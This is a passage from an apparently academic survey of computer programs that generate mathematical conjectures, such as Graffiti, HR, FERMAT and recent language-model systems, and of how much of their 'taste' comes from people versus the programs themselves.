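One could object to the fifth premise that following a rule isn't taste, however good the results. Larson and Van Cleemput reply that the chess computer Deep Blue played intelligent chess even though it examined hundreds of millions of positions per second, which no person does. The comparison works for selecting among candidates, where a program can do well by unfamiliar means, but not for setting the standard, because the rules of chess define winning and nothing comparable defines a worthwhile conjecture.

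### The case for human supply

1. A statement's interest comes from the concepts it connects.
2. People chose the concepts that Graffiti combined.
3. People chose which of its conjectures to show to other mathematicians.
4. Therefore, the interest of the published conjectures came from people.

The first premise is too strong. Graph theorists care about both the domination number and the radius, but the bound "the domination number is at least 1 divided by the radius" is worthless. Any two popular invariants appear together in many true inequalities, most of them weak or obvious, so the concepts can't fully explain why one conjecture is good and another is dull. This is also why popular invariants did not save Forever and Whatever. A more defensible premise is that a statement is unlikely to interest anyone unless at least one of its concepts already does.

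People chose the concepts, but not always with care. When Larson and Van Cleemput looked for lower bounds on the number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes, they included most of the other invariants only because their software already had them. One resulting conjecture was that the number of ways is at least the number of decimal digits minus 1. It held for every even number they tested up to a million, and if true it would imply Goldbach's conjecture. In this case, the importance came entirely from the quantity they wanted to bound, not from the digit count, which is hardly a refined concept.

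Larson and Van Cleemput conclude that the developer of a conjecture generator doesn't need to be an expert in the subject. For their experiments outside their own fields, they paged through books to find invariants and work out which ones experts would want bounds on. A sceptic can answer that experts wrote those books, so the two researchers were still relying on expert judgment, and a program that read the same books would be too.

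A choice that people make by hand can also be built into the program. In one run, the program searched for upper bounds on the domination number and stopped after four graphs with the conjecture that the domination number is at most the matching number. The bound was exact for all four graphs but already known, so Larson and Van Cleemput removed the matching number from the list of invariants by hand and started again. After they adopted Mazur's idea of entering known theorems at the start, nobody had to remove an invariant for this reason. The second premise therefore describes how people used these programs but doesn't show that people must keep doing this work.

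In the 1980s, Fajtlowicz certainly chose which conjectures to show. But according to a footnote in Larson's survey, he thought the Dalmatian heuristic had solved the problem of too many trivial conjectures. DeLaVina's run on the bipartite number supports him, since she sent her colleagues all 16 bounds the heuristic had accepted.

Even if we accept every premise, the conclusion is too strong. The premises show that the published conjectures would have been less interesting without people's choices, but the argument doesn't address whether they would also have been less interesting without the filters. The case for mechanization has the reverse problem, since it shows that the filters mattered but doesn't address whether people's choices did too.

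### The parity reply

Defenders of the program can also reply that if inherited concepts disqualify Graffiti from having taste, they disqualify nearly every mathematician, since mathematicians inherit their vocabulary and standards too. Fan Chung, for example, did not invent distance or independence, or decide by herself that graph theorists should care about bounds. Larson describes mathematics as a collaborative practice and expects mathematicians who work in isolation to do much worse than those who know what their colleagues have done.

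Suppose a supervisor gives a student the same 20 invariants and 80 graphs that Graffiti had and asks her to find the strongest bounds that none of the graphs refutes. She proposes "the average distance is at most the independence number". Most mathematicians would be impressed and call it her conjecture, but they would be less ready to praise her choice of research problem, because her supervisor chose it. The parity reply is therefore right that the program deserves the credit the student would get, but that credit is for selecting among candidates.

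Unlike Graffiti, the student could also tell her supervisor after a week that half the invariants are dull, that a different quantity explains the pattern she keeps finding, or that she would rather work on something else. If she never did anything like this in her career, people would call her a good problem-solver with little taste of her own.

Graffiti has also done part of a supervisor's job. Fajtlowicz experimented with using it in a teaching method that the Texas mathematician R. L. Moore made famous. The program produced conjectures, the students tried to prove or refute them, and the program used any counterexamples they found to produce new conjectures. But Fajtlowicz had still decided that the students should learn graph theory.

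If someone gave Graffiti arbitrary invariants, such as the number of vertices whose degree is a perfect square, the Dalmatian heuristic would run as before and produce bounds just as strong relative to one another. As far as anyone can tell, nobody would want to read them, even if each invariant took as long to compute as the ordinary one it replaced. The computing times have to match because one reason people want bounds on the independence number is that it is so slow to compute. Larson makes a similar prediction about strictly novel invariants. If that prediction is correct, Graffiti's filters cannot distinguish a set of invariants that matters from one that doesn't.

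An experienced graph theorist given the same list would probably complain. She might ask where the invariants came from, look for a connection with something she already cared about, or define a better quantity. She would still have her standards without her usual vocabulary. The parity reply fails here because Graffiti's only indication of what matters is the list of invariants and the user's choice of which one to bound.

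The graph theorist's standards may not be independent of what she inherited. Barkeshli and colleagues imagine two groups of mathematicians who can't communicate with each other, each with an oracle that has access to every provable statement. They ask whether the two groups' mathematics would stay similar or diverge. If it diverged, human standards would depend heavily on history and early choices, and a person's taste would look more like Graffiti's list of invariants. If it stayed similar, the reason might be something in mathematics itself, which a program could perhaps learn to detect. But the reason might also be that both groups have human minds.

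### Shares of credit

One could try to settle the dispute by assigning the people and the program each a percentage of the credit. Suppose we could count the worthwhile conjectures in every 100 that a program outputs, with and without well-chosen invariants, and with and without a filter. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Worthwhile conjectures per 100 outputs | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
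| Arbitrary invariants | 0 | 1 |
| Well-chosen invariants | 1 | 15 |

Removing the filter reduces the number of worthwhile conjectures from 15 to 1, and so does removing the well-chosen invariants instead. If each gets credit for the 14 conjectures lost without it, the credits add up to 28, although there are only 15 worthwhile conjectures.

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result so that the shares add up to the whole. His method adds the contributors one at a time, records how much each adds, and averages those amounts over every possible order. Here, whichever factor comes first adds 1 conjecture and the other then adds 14, so each receives (1 + 14)/2 = 7.5. The shares are equal because the table is symmetrical. They don't identify which conjectures belong to the filter, and 13 of the 15 exist only because both factors were present.

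The credit each part seems to deserve therefore depends on what one takes for granted. A graph theorist who has known the invariants for years credits the filter with raising the number from 1 to 15. A programmer who thinks anyone could write the filter credits the mathematician's invariants with the same increase. Both read the table correctly. A third factor, such as the Lisp representation in AM's case, would add more combinations and more orders to average over.

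The table also gives the number of worthwhile conjectures per 100 outputs rather than the total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the program without a filter prints 10,000 conjectures from well-chosen invariants and 100 of them are worthwhile. The filter cuts the list to 100, of which 15 are worthwhile. The share of worthwhile conjectures rises from 1 to 15 per cent, but the filter discards 85 good ones. Its benefit is that it saves readers' time, and a machine that could read and test all 10,000 might do better without it.

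A person also wrote the filter. If designing a rule counts as exercising the taste behind it, people deserve all the credit for the 15 conjectures. The program gets credit for every rejection it made if only applying the rule counts. This disagreement is about what credit means, so the numbers can't resolve it.

Colton uses a simpler test for discovery. If the user already knew at least a sketch of a result, as mathematicians usually do when they turn to the computer, then the computer only facilitated it. In his example, the vertices of a graph are the divisors of a number, and an edge joins two divisors if one divides the other. He wanted to know which numbers give a graph that can be drawn on paper without edges crossing. He used a short program to find where the boundary fell, then proved that the only such numbers are 1 and those of the form p, p², p³, pq or p²q, where p and q are different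 primes. The question and the general idea were his, so the computer only filled in details. By this test Graffiti did discover its best conjectures, since Fajtlowicz did not know them beforehand. But the test only identifies who found a statement, and someone else may have judged it worth finding.

### Fine-tuning and curation

Researchers in computational creativity, who build programs that make jokes, poems, pictures and mathematics, have tried to measure how much of a program's success its author arranged in advance. Ritchie (2001) proposed formal criteria for rating how creatively a program has behaved. Colton, Pease and Ritchie (2001), in *The Effect of Input Knowledge on Creativity*, extended them to what people put into the program, which includes its procedures and settings as well as its data. Their definitions are:

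- The inspiring set I contains the items, usually valuable ones, that guided the program's designer.
- For input knowledge K, V_K is the set of valuable items in the program's output.
- The re-inventions R_K are the items in V_K that were already in I.
- The creative set C_K is everything else of value, so C_K = V_K − R_K.
- A part K′ of the input is creatively irrelevant if removing it leaves the valuable output unchanged, and creatively useful if only some of the valuable output remains and nothing valuable replaces the rest.

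Colton and colleagues call a program fine-tuned when some of its input does more to reproduce known items than to generate new ones of value. Suppose removing one rule from a program costs it four famous concepts and one good new one. That rule looks fine-tuned. If the losses were one famous concept and four new ones, it would look like a general method. (These numbers are also invented.)

Colton and colleagues base the objection to fine-tuning on the philosopher Karl Popper's rule against ad hoc explanations. If someone says a rat died because it ate poison, the dead rat can't be the only evidence. Poison in its stomach would be independent evidence. Similarly, if an author tailors a program to produce prime numbers, the program earns no credit for producing them and must produce something else of value to earn any.

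HR's developers added each of its seven general production rules so that it could re-invent a well-known concept it had previously missed. Although this sounds like fine-tuning, the rule that counts divisors to define primes also counts them to define refactorable numbers, so without it HR would lose new concepts as well as old ones. AM's step from collections to numbers looks more like fine-tuning. Colton and colleagues accept Ritchie and Hanna's evidence that this step depended on carefully crafted knowledge, and say that this makes them less willing to call AM creative.

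Graffiti does well on this test. Its best conjectures were new, so Fajtlowicz can't have designed the program to reproduce them. But the test doesn't address the sceptic's complaint, which is that people gave Graffiti quantities about which almost any strong new bound would be welcome. Under these definitions, such quantities count as creatively useful input, which credits the program's design but leaves open whose judgment made them useful.

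The definitions also fit the Dalmatian heuristic poorly, because removing an invariant can add conjectures as well as delete them. In the earlier example with four graphs, removing the number of degree-one vertices deletes an easy bound but restores Chung's theorem. If both count as valuable, the program loses one valuable result and gains another, so the invariant is neither irrelevant nor useful by these definitions.

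Besides fine-tuning, Colton and Wiggins consider how people select from a program's output. In many projects, the author scrutinises the output and shows only the best examples, so Colton and Wiggins propose a "curation coefficient" to reflect this. A simple version is the share of the output that a person selects. This share varied widely across the earlier experiments.

| Run | Items a person looked at | Items passed on | Share |
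|---|---|---|---|
| DeLaVina's rerun of the 1980s version, sums of invariants | 115 | 7 | 6% |
| Her run of Graffiti.pc on the bipartite number | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| HR's ten-minute run, sequences not already in the encyclopedia | 182 | 137 | 75% |

The first two rows suggest that the Dalmatian heuristic replaced much of the selection Fajtlowicz once did by eye. But what counted as passing an item on varied. DeLaVina sent her 16 bounds to a small mailing list that included people who already worked on such conjectures, whereas HR's developers only judged their 137 sequences to be worth investigating.

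A high share can also come from a tolerant author, and a low share doesn't prove that the author chose well. Larson and Van Cleemput reported only those conjectures about the independence number that attracted Larson because they were simple or resembled known bounds. In their run on small, difficult graphs, he picked four that had passed a check on every graph with up to ten vertices. Two were false, with counterexamples of 11 and 14 vertices.

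Another way to divide the work is by the qualities that make a program's output good. In their survey of discovery programs, Colton and colleagues report four measures from the computer scientist Raúl Valdés-Pérez, which are novelty, plausibility, intelligibility and interestingness. He also distinguished programs that model how people make discoveries from programs that collaborate with scientists, and Graffiti is of the second kind. It achieved much of its novelty and plausibility by calculation. Its conjectures are intelligible because Fajtlowicz chose short inequalities as their form, and Valdés-Pérez noted how easy they are to understand. The two sides disagree about the fourth measure, interestingness. On the evidence so far, the program made the bounds strong, but people supplied the reasons for wanting them.

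### Who revised the standard

People with taste change their minds about what is good, and in Graffiti's case Fajtlowicz did this. When the output displeased him, he wrote beagle, abandoned Forever and Whatever, and replaced most of his old filters with the Dalmatian heuristic. The program did tighten its own standard, since each bound it accepted made the next one harder to accept. But it could not conclude from a page of dull conjectures that beating earlier bounds was the wrong test.

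Barkeshli and colleagues had three language models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.4 Pro, rate several discovery systems on ten criteria. In all three sets of ratings, Graffiti selects a small number of its proposals as discoveries but cannot produce a research programme. The ratings are weak evidence because the models may only have repeated what people have written about Graffiti.

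A program can change its own standard, as HR did for a computer artist called The Painting Fool. Colton and Wiggins describe how the artist arranged hundreds of rectangles into a city skyline by an evolutionary method, which favours arrangements that score well on a given function. People wrote the original function by hand, using relations between the rectangles' size, shape, colour and position. HR received the concepts behind it and invented ten new functions, and the software evolved a skyline for each. One new function rewarded more buildings in the centre, and its skyline had buildings on top of one another.

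Here HR revised the standard and left the vocabulary alone, the reverse of what it usually does in mathematics. But nothing in the account suggests that HR had detected a flaw in the old function, and Colton and Wiggins, not the program, judged the stacked buildings a novel idea. Fajtlowicz replaced his filters because he had seen what was wrong with their output. To do the same, a program would need a further standard for judging its current one, and someone would have to supply that standard or let the program learn it.

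People face the same regress. Larson and Van Cleemput answer that mathematical research has no external criterion of value, and that the only way to determine its value is to engage the community of people who do and use mathematics. On this view, Fajtlowicz's displeasure did not settle a conjecture's value either, since other mathematicians could ignore conjectures he liked. A program, likewise, could revise its standard well only if it had some access to the community's reactions. Mathematicians gave Graffiti counterexamples, which showed that a conjecture was false, but it never received the information that a true conjecture was boring.

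### Experiments that would decide between the views

The most useful experiment would replace the invented numbers in the credit table with real ones. Larson and Van Cleemput's program is open source, so anyone could run it on two lists of graph invariants, one standard and one arbitrary, matched for computing time. For each list, the Dalmatian heuristic would produce one set of conjectures, and a second set would be a random sample of inequalities of the same length that hold for the same stored graphs. Graph theorists would then say which conjectures they would spend a week on.

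The filter's conjectures about standard invariants should do much better than the random ones if the filter contributes a great deal, but only about as well if people's choice of concepts explains nearly everything. Any success with arbitrary invariants would count against Larson's prediction and suggest that strong bounds can interest people regardless of what they are about. The main difficulty is that experts would recognise the arbitrary invariants at once. One remedy is to put a standard invariant on one side of every inequality and vary only the other side, which would also show whether a new quantity can become interesting through its relation to an old one.

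A blind comparison with human conjectures would test whether Graffiti's output is good by mathematicians' standards. Researchers often use such tests to reduce bias against computers, but Colton and Wiggins think that asking people which work they prefer, without telling them how it was made, may be the wrong question. It can also reward a program for imitating a familiar style. How a work was made matters greatly in modern art, and an art dealer who took part in such a test would surprise nobody by spotting the computer's pictures but would look foolish if she missed them.

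Some of these objections are weaker in mathematics, where a conjecture's truth and consequences don't depend on its author's life. But a program could still score well by producing inequalities that look like published ones. Comparing a program's raw output with published conjectures would also be unfair to the program, because mathematicians have usually dropped the conjectures they doubt before publishing. A better control would be to give several mathematicians the same invariants and stored graphs as the program for a day and collect everything they wrote down.

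The same method could test Fajtlowicz's judgment. Judges could receive the five conjectures he marked from DeLaVina's list of 92, five chosen from it at random, and the five with the highest touch numbers, without knowing which were which. Five is too few for a firm conclusion, so someone would have to repeat the test with other lists and other mathematicians. If his choices did no better than the random ones, the third premise of the case for human supply would be much weaker. If they did much better, he would have recognized something that the filters missed.

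All these experiments would be easier to interpret if researchers counted every conjecture their programs produced, including those nobody announced. For example, Larson found roughly 50 conjectures in papers by AutoGraphiX's developers and estimated that the program had made perhaps 12 of them automatically. People had typically come up with the others by spotting a pattern in the program's graphs and plots, but the papers often left a conjecture's origin unclear. Larson asked for full lists of what the program produces for quantities that graph theorists obviously care about. Readers could use such lists to work out how many conjectures a person had rejected for each one published, and to check whether the rejected ones were any worse.

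## Measures of interestingness learned from data

Fajtlowicz, Lenat and HR's developers wrote their criteria of interest by hand and revised them when they disliked the output. More recently, researchers have had computers fit the criteria to examples, or search for criteria that do well on a test. Researchers no longer have to put the criteria into words, but someone still has to supply the examples or the test, and these reflect a judgment about what is worth finding.

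### A search that rewards rediscovery

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, searched for rating rules like those in HR. They built FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops a mathematical theory one step at a time from a few starting definitions. At each step, the program can make a new definition with one of nine production rules, make a conjecture with one of four others, or try to settle a conjecture with the theorem prover Z3. The production rules follow HR's design.

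In this work, an interestingness measure is a short Python program that gives each concept or statement a score, based on its place in the theory so far. FERMAT picks definitions at random, favouring those with high scores. It then tries some of the steps that use them and scores the results to choose the next step.

The search for a good measure imitates evolution. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads some of the best measures so far and writes a new one. FERMAT then runs with the new measure. Measures that perform better are more likely to serve as examples for later ones. In the version called EvoAbstract, a language model also extracts useful pieces of code from the best measures every eight rounds for later measures to reuse. Without this step, the method is close to an earlier one called FunSearch.

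Tsoukalas and colleagues score each measure by counting how many items FERMAT produces, when using it, from a list they drew up in advance. The list for number theory has 180 definitions, theorems and conjectures, mostly from an introductory textbook. The list for the finite field with 27 elements (a number system where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide) has 67 items. The table gives the average number of listed items FERMAT found in a 60-second run.

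| Measure | Number theory from zero, successor and equality | Number theory from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Five HR measures with equal weights | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| Best of 64 measures by GPT-4o, without a search | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
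| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The evolved measures found more than twice as many items as any measure from HR when starting from basic arithmetic, but the gain was much smaller from the barest starting point. Comprehensibility, the best of the HR measures, gives higher scores to concepts that take fewer steps to build.

The comparison favours the evolved measures because the search tuned them on the same list that the researchers used to score them, while HR's measures were not fitted to that list. A fairer test would keep part of the list out of the search and count only discoveries from that part. The result for novelty is also doubtful. As Tsoukalas and colleagues print the formula, a concept scores higher when more of the other concepts share its examples, which is the reverse of novelty in HR.

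Human judgment enters through the list, because a run earns nothing for a good concept that is missing from the textbook. Runs are therefore rewarded only for what Wang called "looking backwards". Gangloff, whose own study comes next, describes this system as learning interestingness from its own exploration, independently of what people select. That is true of the code the language model writes, but the reward depends on the list. A measure that leads to old concepts might also lead to new ones, as HR's rule for counting divisors did, but this experiment doesn't test that.

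The evolved measures also rated equality too highly, which led to many redundant or empty statements. Starting from basic arithmetic, FERMAT reached the concept of a prime number, but by then its theory had grown so large that it rarely took the useful steps involving primes.

### Learning from theorems that mathematicians single out

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, learned from choices that mathematicians had already made for their own purposes. The choices come from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, a system in which a computer checks every proof. Gangloff took 237,115 theorems from Mathlib and recorded three ways in which people single some of them out:

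- A theorem is marked if the notes at the top of its file include it among the main results. There are 3,205 of these.
- A theorem is listed if it appears on one of four lists that accompany the library, such as a list of 100 famous theorems or the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
- A theorem is named if the comment attached to it calls it by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem". There are 1,684 of these.

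The three groups overlap very little. For each theorem, Gangloff calculated features that are available as soon as it is proved. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its number of hypotheses, how improbable it is according to a language model, and how much it differs from earlier results. Others describe the proof, such as its length relative to the statement, how many branches of mathematics it draws on, and its dependency height, which is the length of the longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem. Gangloff then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to give each feature a weight so that the weighted sum separated the chosen theorems from the rest as well as possible, and tested the weights on files not used in the fitting.

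The result of each test is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a measure ranks a chosen theorem above an unchosen one when both are picked at random. Suppose two chosen theorems score 9 and 4, and three unchosen ones score 6, 3 and 2. The chosen theorem has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Gangloff compared theorems only with others from the same branch of mathematics.

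| Measure | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features available after the proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge combined | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |
| Dependency height alone | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |

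Wang considered a theorem deep if its statement is short and all its possible proofs are long. The ratio of proof length to statement length approximates this criterion, using only the proof in the library. The ratio does clearly better than chance, so Wang's idea had some merit. But dependency height does better on all three labels, and the full set of features does better still.

More surprisingly, when Gangloff added the features for later use to the others, the scores barely changed. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that a discovery program could rank its theorems by how much they shorten other proofs, and Gangloff's features for later use included a measure of this kind. In Mathlib, at least, the theorems that other proofs rely on most are often not the ones people choose to highlight.

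The language-model judge, Qwen2.5-32B from 2024, rated each theorem from 0 to 9 for how significant mathematicians would consider it. Gangloff hid the theorems' names because a name might reveal that a result is famous. When the judge could also read the proof, it did about as well as the features on marked and named theorems, and better on listed ones. Gangloff attributes its advantage on listed theorems to its knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey. Far stronger models now exist, so the comparison doesn't show how good a language-model judge could be today.

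An AUROC near 0.8 is less impressive for a filter than it sounds, because only one theorem in 74 is marked. As a rough illustration, suppose that the scores of marked and unmarked theorems follow bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.783. A cutoff that passes 1 per cent of the unmarked theorems then lets through about 2,340 of them and about 360 marked ones. Only about one in eight of the theorems that pass is marked, although that is ten times the rate from picking at random.

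### Shared standards and personal taste

Gangloff also asked how far the three groups of people agree. A single set of shared weights ranked the theorems for all three labels, and Gangloff compared its results with those of weights fitted to each label separately:

share = (AUROC with shared weights − ½) / (AUROC with own weights − ½)

This is (0.758 − 0.5)/(0.783 − 0.5), or 91 per cent, for marked theorems, 99 per cent for listed theorems and 98 per cent for named ones. The shared weights favour new results that have explicit hypotheses and whose proofs are long relative to their statements, rest on deep chains of earlier results and draw on several branches of mathematics.

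Separate weights for each branch of mathematics did no better than common ones. Individual mathematicians did differ in their preferences, though the effect was small. Gangloff looked at which of their results 500 prolific authors chose to state in the introductions to their papers. Gangloff then split each author's papers into two halves and measured how the author's preferences departed from the average in each. These departures had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27 between halves from the same author and 0.01 between halves from different authors.

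The agreement could reflect something about good theorems or just a common education. Two other proof libraries, with different communities and different logics, offer a partial check. In Metamath's main library, one of the two, weights fitted to Mathlib picked out theorems from the list of 100 almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath's own library (0.769 against 0.778). But both libraries are checked against the same famous list, so this result doesn't rule out a common education.

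### From theorems to conjectures and definitions

The features in Gangloff's study are available before anyone uses a theorem, but most of the useful ones require a proof, and a conjecture generator has only the statement. With statement features alone, the AUROC for marked theorems drops to 0.674, below the judge's 0.759, though it stays near 0.8 for the other two labels. Larson objected that Wang's criterion ranks only theorems that already have proofs, and the same objection applies to much of this measure.

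The comparison also covers only statements that people had already selected. Somebody thought each theorem in Mathlib was worth writing down and proving in a form a computer can check, if only as a step towards another theorem. The measure has learned to distinguish main results from supporting ones, but a conjecture generator's raw output includes statements much worse than either.

The inequality about perfect-square degrees would probably score well on most of Gangloff's features if its proof were long and built on many earlier results, because none of the features measures whether anyone cares about the concepts involved. A language-model judge might do better, since it was trained on a great deal of writing about what mathematicians study.

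Two further experiments more directly test the kind of choice a program has to make. In the first, Gangloff took 1,467 of the chosen theorems and had a language model write close variants, such as special cases, weaker versions and generalizations. An automated prover proved the variants, so a measure could not score well by ranking false statements lower. At first, a measure fitted for this task ranked the original theorem above all its variants in 55 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for a random choice.

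Most of that success came from a leak. Some of the features recorded how probable a statement was under a language model, given the preceding part of the file. That part leads up to the original theorem, so the original was more probable than its variants. Without those features, the share fell to 33 per cent. Even this modest advantage didn't carry over to types of variant that Gangloff had left out of the fitting. When special cases were left out, for example, the measure ranked the special case above the original in 84 per cent of pairs. The language-model judge ranked the original first in 34 per cent of the groups.

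This is a serious weakness for conjecture-making, because generators produce large families of similar statements. Graffiti's Dalmatian heuristic, by contrast, rejects weaker versions of a bound by calculation. A program could therefore use a learned measure to choose which quantity to bound and the heuristic to choose among the bounds, although Gangloff's results don't show that the learned measure would choose quantities well.

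The second experiment, which concerned definitions, gives some reason for doubt. Mathlib's notes mark 2,735 of its 43,306 definitions as main ones. Features of a definition's form predicted these with an AUROC of only 0.609, compared with 0.677 for later use and 0.549 for the judge. Weights learned from theorems were almost useless for definitions, at 0.522. Gangloff also tried to forecast which definitions people would use most, but once their use up to July 2024 was known, their form added nothing to the forecast.

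Learning to select among finished theorems therefore looks much easier than learning to choose which concepts to define. A good definition makes other work possible, but that work doesn't exist yet when someone proposes the definition. Gangloff suggests that a program could keep a new definition provisionally, try to prove things with it, and then judge it by its use. HR already did something similar when it re-rated a concept after proving a conjecture about it. But the use that Gangloff measured in Mathlib came from many people who were free to ignore a definition, whereas a program working alone would be judging how useful its definitions are to itself.

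Gangloff's negative result for definitions applies only to the features in the study, and better features might narrow the gap. Later citations of theorems are also hard to predict. Within research papers from 2010 to 2018, Gangloff tried to predict which numbered results later authors would cite. The features and the judge together scored 0.601. Two choices by the paper's own authors, whether to state the result in the introduction and whether to call it a theorem or something lesser, predicted citations slightly better, scoring 0.625. Adding the features and the judge to those choices raised the score by 0.025.

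### How closely language models' ratings match people's

A language-model judge can stand in for human readers only if its ratings match theirs. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) compared 12 language models with 63 people recruited online, all with some experience of college mathematics. Each person rated ten of 18 problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. The 18 comprised eight problems from American school contests, a variant of each, and two controls.

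For each model, the researchers calculated R², the square of the correlation between its average ratings and people's. An R² of 1 means one set of averages predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means there is no linear relation. The models ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. When the researchers compared one half of the people with the other half, R² was 0.72, so the best models predicted the average rating about as well as another group of people would. But the comparison used only 18 problems, and one of the controls was "What is 28 + 13?" Agreeing with people that such a sum is dull can raise a model's correlation without showing much judgment.

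The models' ratings also differed from people's in ways the averages don't show. People's ratings of interest were only moderately related to their ratings of difficulty, with an average R² of 0.47. For models trained to reason at length before they answer, the figure was 0.9 or more. These models may largely have been rating difficulty rather than interest. That would be a poor way to choose research problems, since a pointless question can be very hard.

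Ratings also varied far more from person to person than across repeated answers from one model. Only Mistral 7B, a small model, came close to the human spread of ratings. Combining answers from four models matched the human spread about as well as a second group of people did. A single judge that filters conjectures for a whole field could therefore remove statements that a minority of mathematicians would have liked.

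The most relevant result for conjecture generators comes from a smaller follow-up in which three models wrote 90 contest problems. The researchers removed the invalid ones by hand, and 30 new participants rated the rest. The average ratings were around 60 out of 100 for all three models, so people found many of the problems engaging. But the judges predicted these ratings much less well than they had for human-written problems. The best judge had a correlation of 0.34 with people's ratings (an R² of about 0.11), and with so few problems even that could be due to chance. A program that both writes and selects its own problems needs a judge that works on machine-written ones, and a good record on human-written problems did not guarantee this.

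None of these participants was choosing a research problem. Mishra and colleagues also asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, who know far more mathematics than the other participants, what makes a problem interesting. The contestants' answers varied widely, while most models gave each reason nearly the same importance every time. But contest problems have known solutions and take hours at most, so what makes one interesting may not make a research question worth a year's work.

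### What recent generators still take from people

*Graffiti3Loop*, by Hu, Douglas and colleagues, describes the newest program to carry Graffiti's name. It still forms conjectures about graphs from tables of invariants, but also translates them into Lean and tries to settle them. Three open language models trained to write Lean proofs, working without other tools, settled none of a batch of 330 selected conjectures, partly because their proofs referred to parts of the library that had moved or were missing. AI agents with tools and human guidance then proved 17 and disproved 25. Computer searches found counterexamples to another 85, and a limited search found none for the remaining 203.

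At least 110 of the 330, or a third, are therefore false. Brewster and colleagues refuted a smaller share of Graffiti's list in 1995, though the two searches are not directly comparable. Graffiti3Loop automates much of the checking that Graffiti's readers once did, but, like Graffiti, it gets no information about which true conjectures are boring.

Judging novelty also still requires a record of what people already know. AutoGraphForge, another generator from 2026, filters for novelty using a list of 559 known relations, far more than the handful of known theorems that Larson and Van Cleemput entered before a run.

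Other generators use a language model to propose conjectures. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (Das, 2026) describes HypothesiX, which combines GPT-5 with an extra reasoning layer and produced 78 conjectures about prime numbers. Das assesses it by the mathematician Bryan Birch's test, which requires an AI to make its discovery without human intervention, find a concrete structure and spark new research.

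Das asked HypothesiX for a "simple yet non-trivial" inequality between the number of primes and the number of twin primes (primes that differ by two) up to x. This prompt names both quantities and the form of the statement, so Das chose at least as much as a user of Graffiti's later versions did, although Das argues that the prompt gives only a general topic.

HypothesiX did contribute a new function, B_Q(x), for the inequality. When Q = 6, the function relies on the fact that every prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, and each pair of twin primes above 3 has one of each kind. B₆(x) counts the primes of each kind and takes the smaller count. The number of twin prime pairs can't exceed this, apart from small exceptions at the ends of the range. For other values of Q, the function takes the smaller count for each suitable pair of remainders and adds up the results.

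HypothesiX generated the conjecture that the number of twin-prime pairs up to x is at most B_Q(x) + 2, for every x ≥ 7 and every Q that is a multiple of 6 with no repeated prime factor. Das found no exception in computer tests and writes that current methods can't prove it. The argument above does prove the case Q = 6, since the only exceptions are the pair 3 and 5 and at most one pair that straddles x. But the general statement is false when x = 13 and Q = 30,030, the product of the primes up to 13. The function ignores primes that divide Q, so B_Q(13) is 0 and the conjecture allows at most two pairs, but there are three: 3 and 5, 5 and 7, and 11 and 13.

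One bad conjecture out of 78 is weak evidence about the others, but Das chose this family to show that the output is novel and important. Das also proposes an automatic score for non-triviality. It represents known conjectures as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, then measures how far a new conjecture lies from the centre of those points, adjusting for how widely they spread in each direction. Das selected the known conjectures, so the score depends on human judgment, much as FERMAT does through its textbook.

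Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, leave even more to the language model. Their system aims at problems on the scale of the Riemann hypothesis. GPT Pro proposed 20 candidates and scored each out of ten for how fundamental, novel and significant it was, giving scores from 2 to 9. The researchers then translated the candidates into Lean and checked whether Lean accepted each statement as well formed, whether a library search could settle it at once, and whether a simple automatic prover could prove it. All 20 were well formed, and neither the search nor the prover settled any of them, which the researchers count as a sign of substance.

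The printed examples of Lean code show why these results mean little. The code doesn't define the mathematical objects or the properties it assigns to them. It amounts to the claim that anything with certain labelled properties also has another. No prover could derive one undefined property from others, whatever the conjecture was about. Two of the 20 candidates are titled "Multi Direction Candidate Screening Draft" and "Three Direction Conjecture List", so they were probably not single conjectures. GPT Pro scored both at 2 out of 10 on every scale, yet both passed all three formal checks.

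GPT Pro's scores are therefore the only evidence that any of the candidates is worth a mathematician's time, and the same model wrote the candidates. One of Barkeshli and colleagues' criteria for a discovery program is that independent tests, such as evaluation by people, should confirm its choice of discoveries. Wong and colleagues did not include such a test in their evaluation.

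## Tests of how well language models choose research questions

Unlike Wong and colleagues, other researchers have tested language models' choices against an independent standard. Nearly all of these tests are in machine learning, where papers appear quickly and many experiments take only hours. They differ mainly in the standard used, which can be what researchers went on to do, experts' ratings, or the measured result of an experiment.

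### Agreement with what researchers did next

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six language models search the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals in all. The fields were machine learning systems, code generation, world models (programs that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. They compared the proposals with papers that people in those fields published between January and August 2026. Most of the models were small or fast, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so stronger models might do better.

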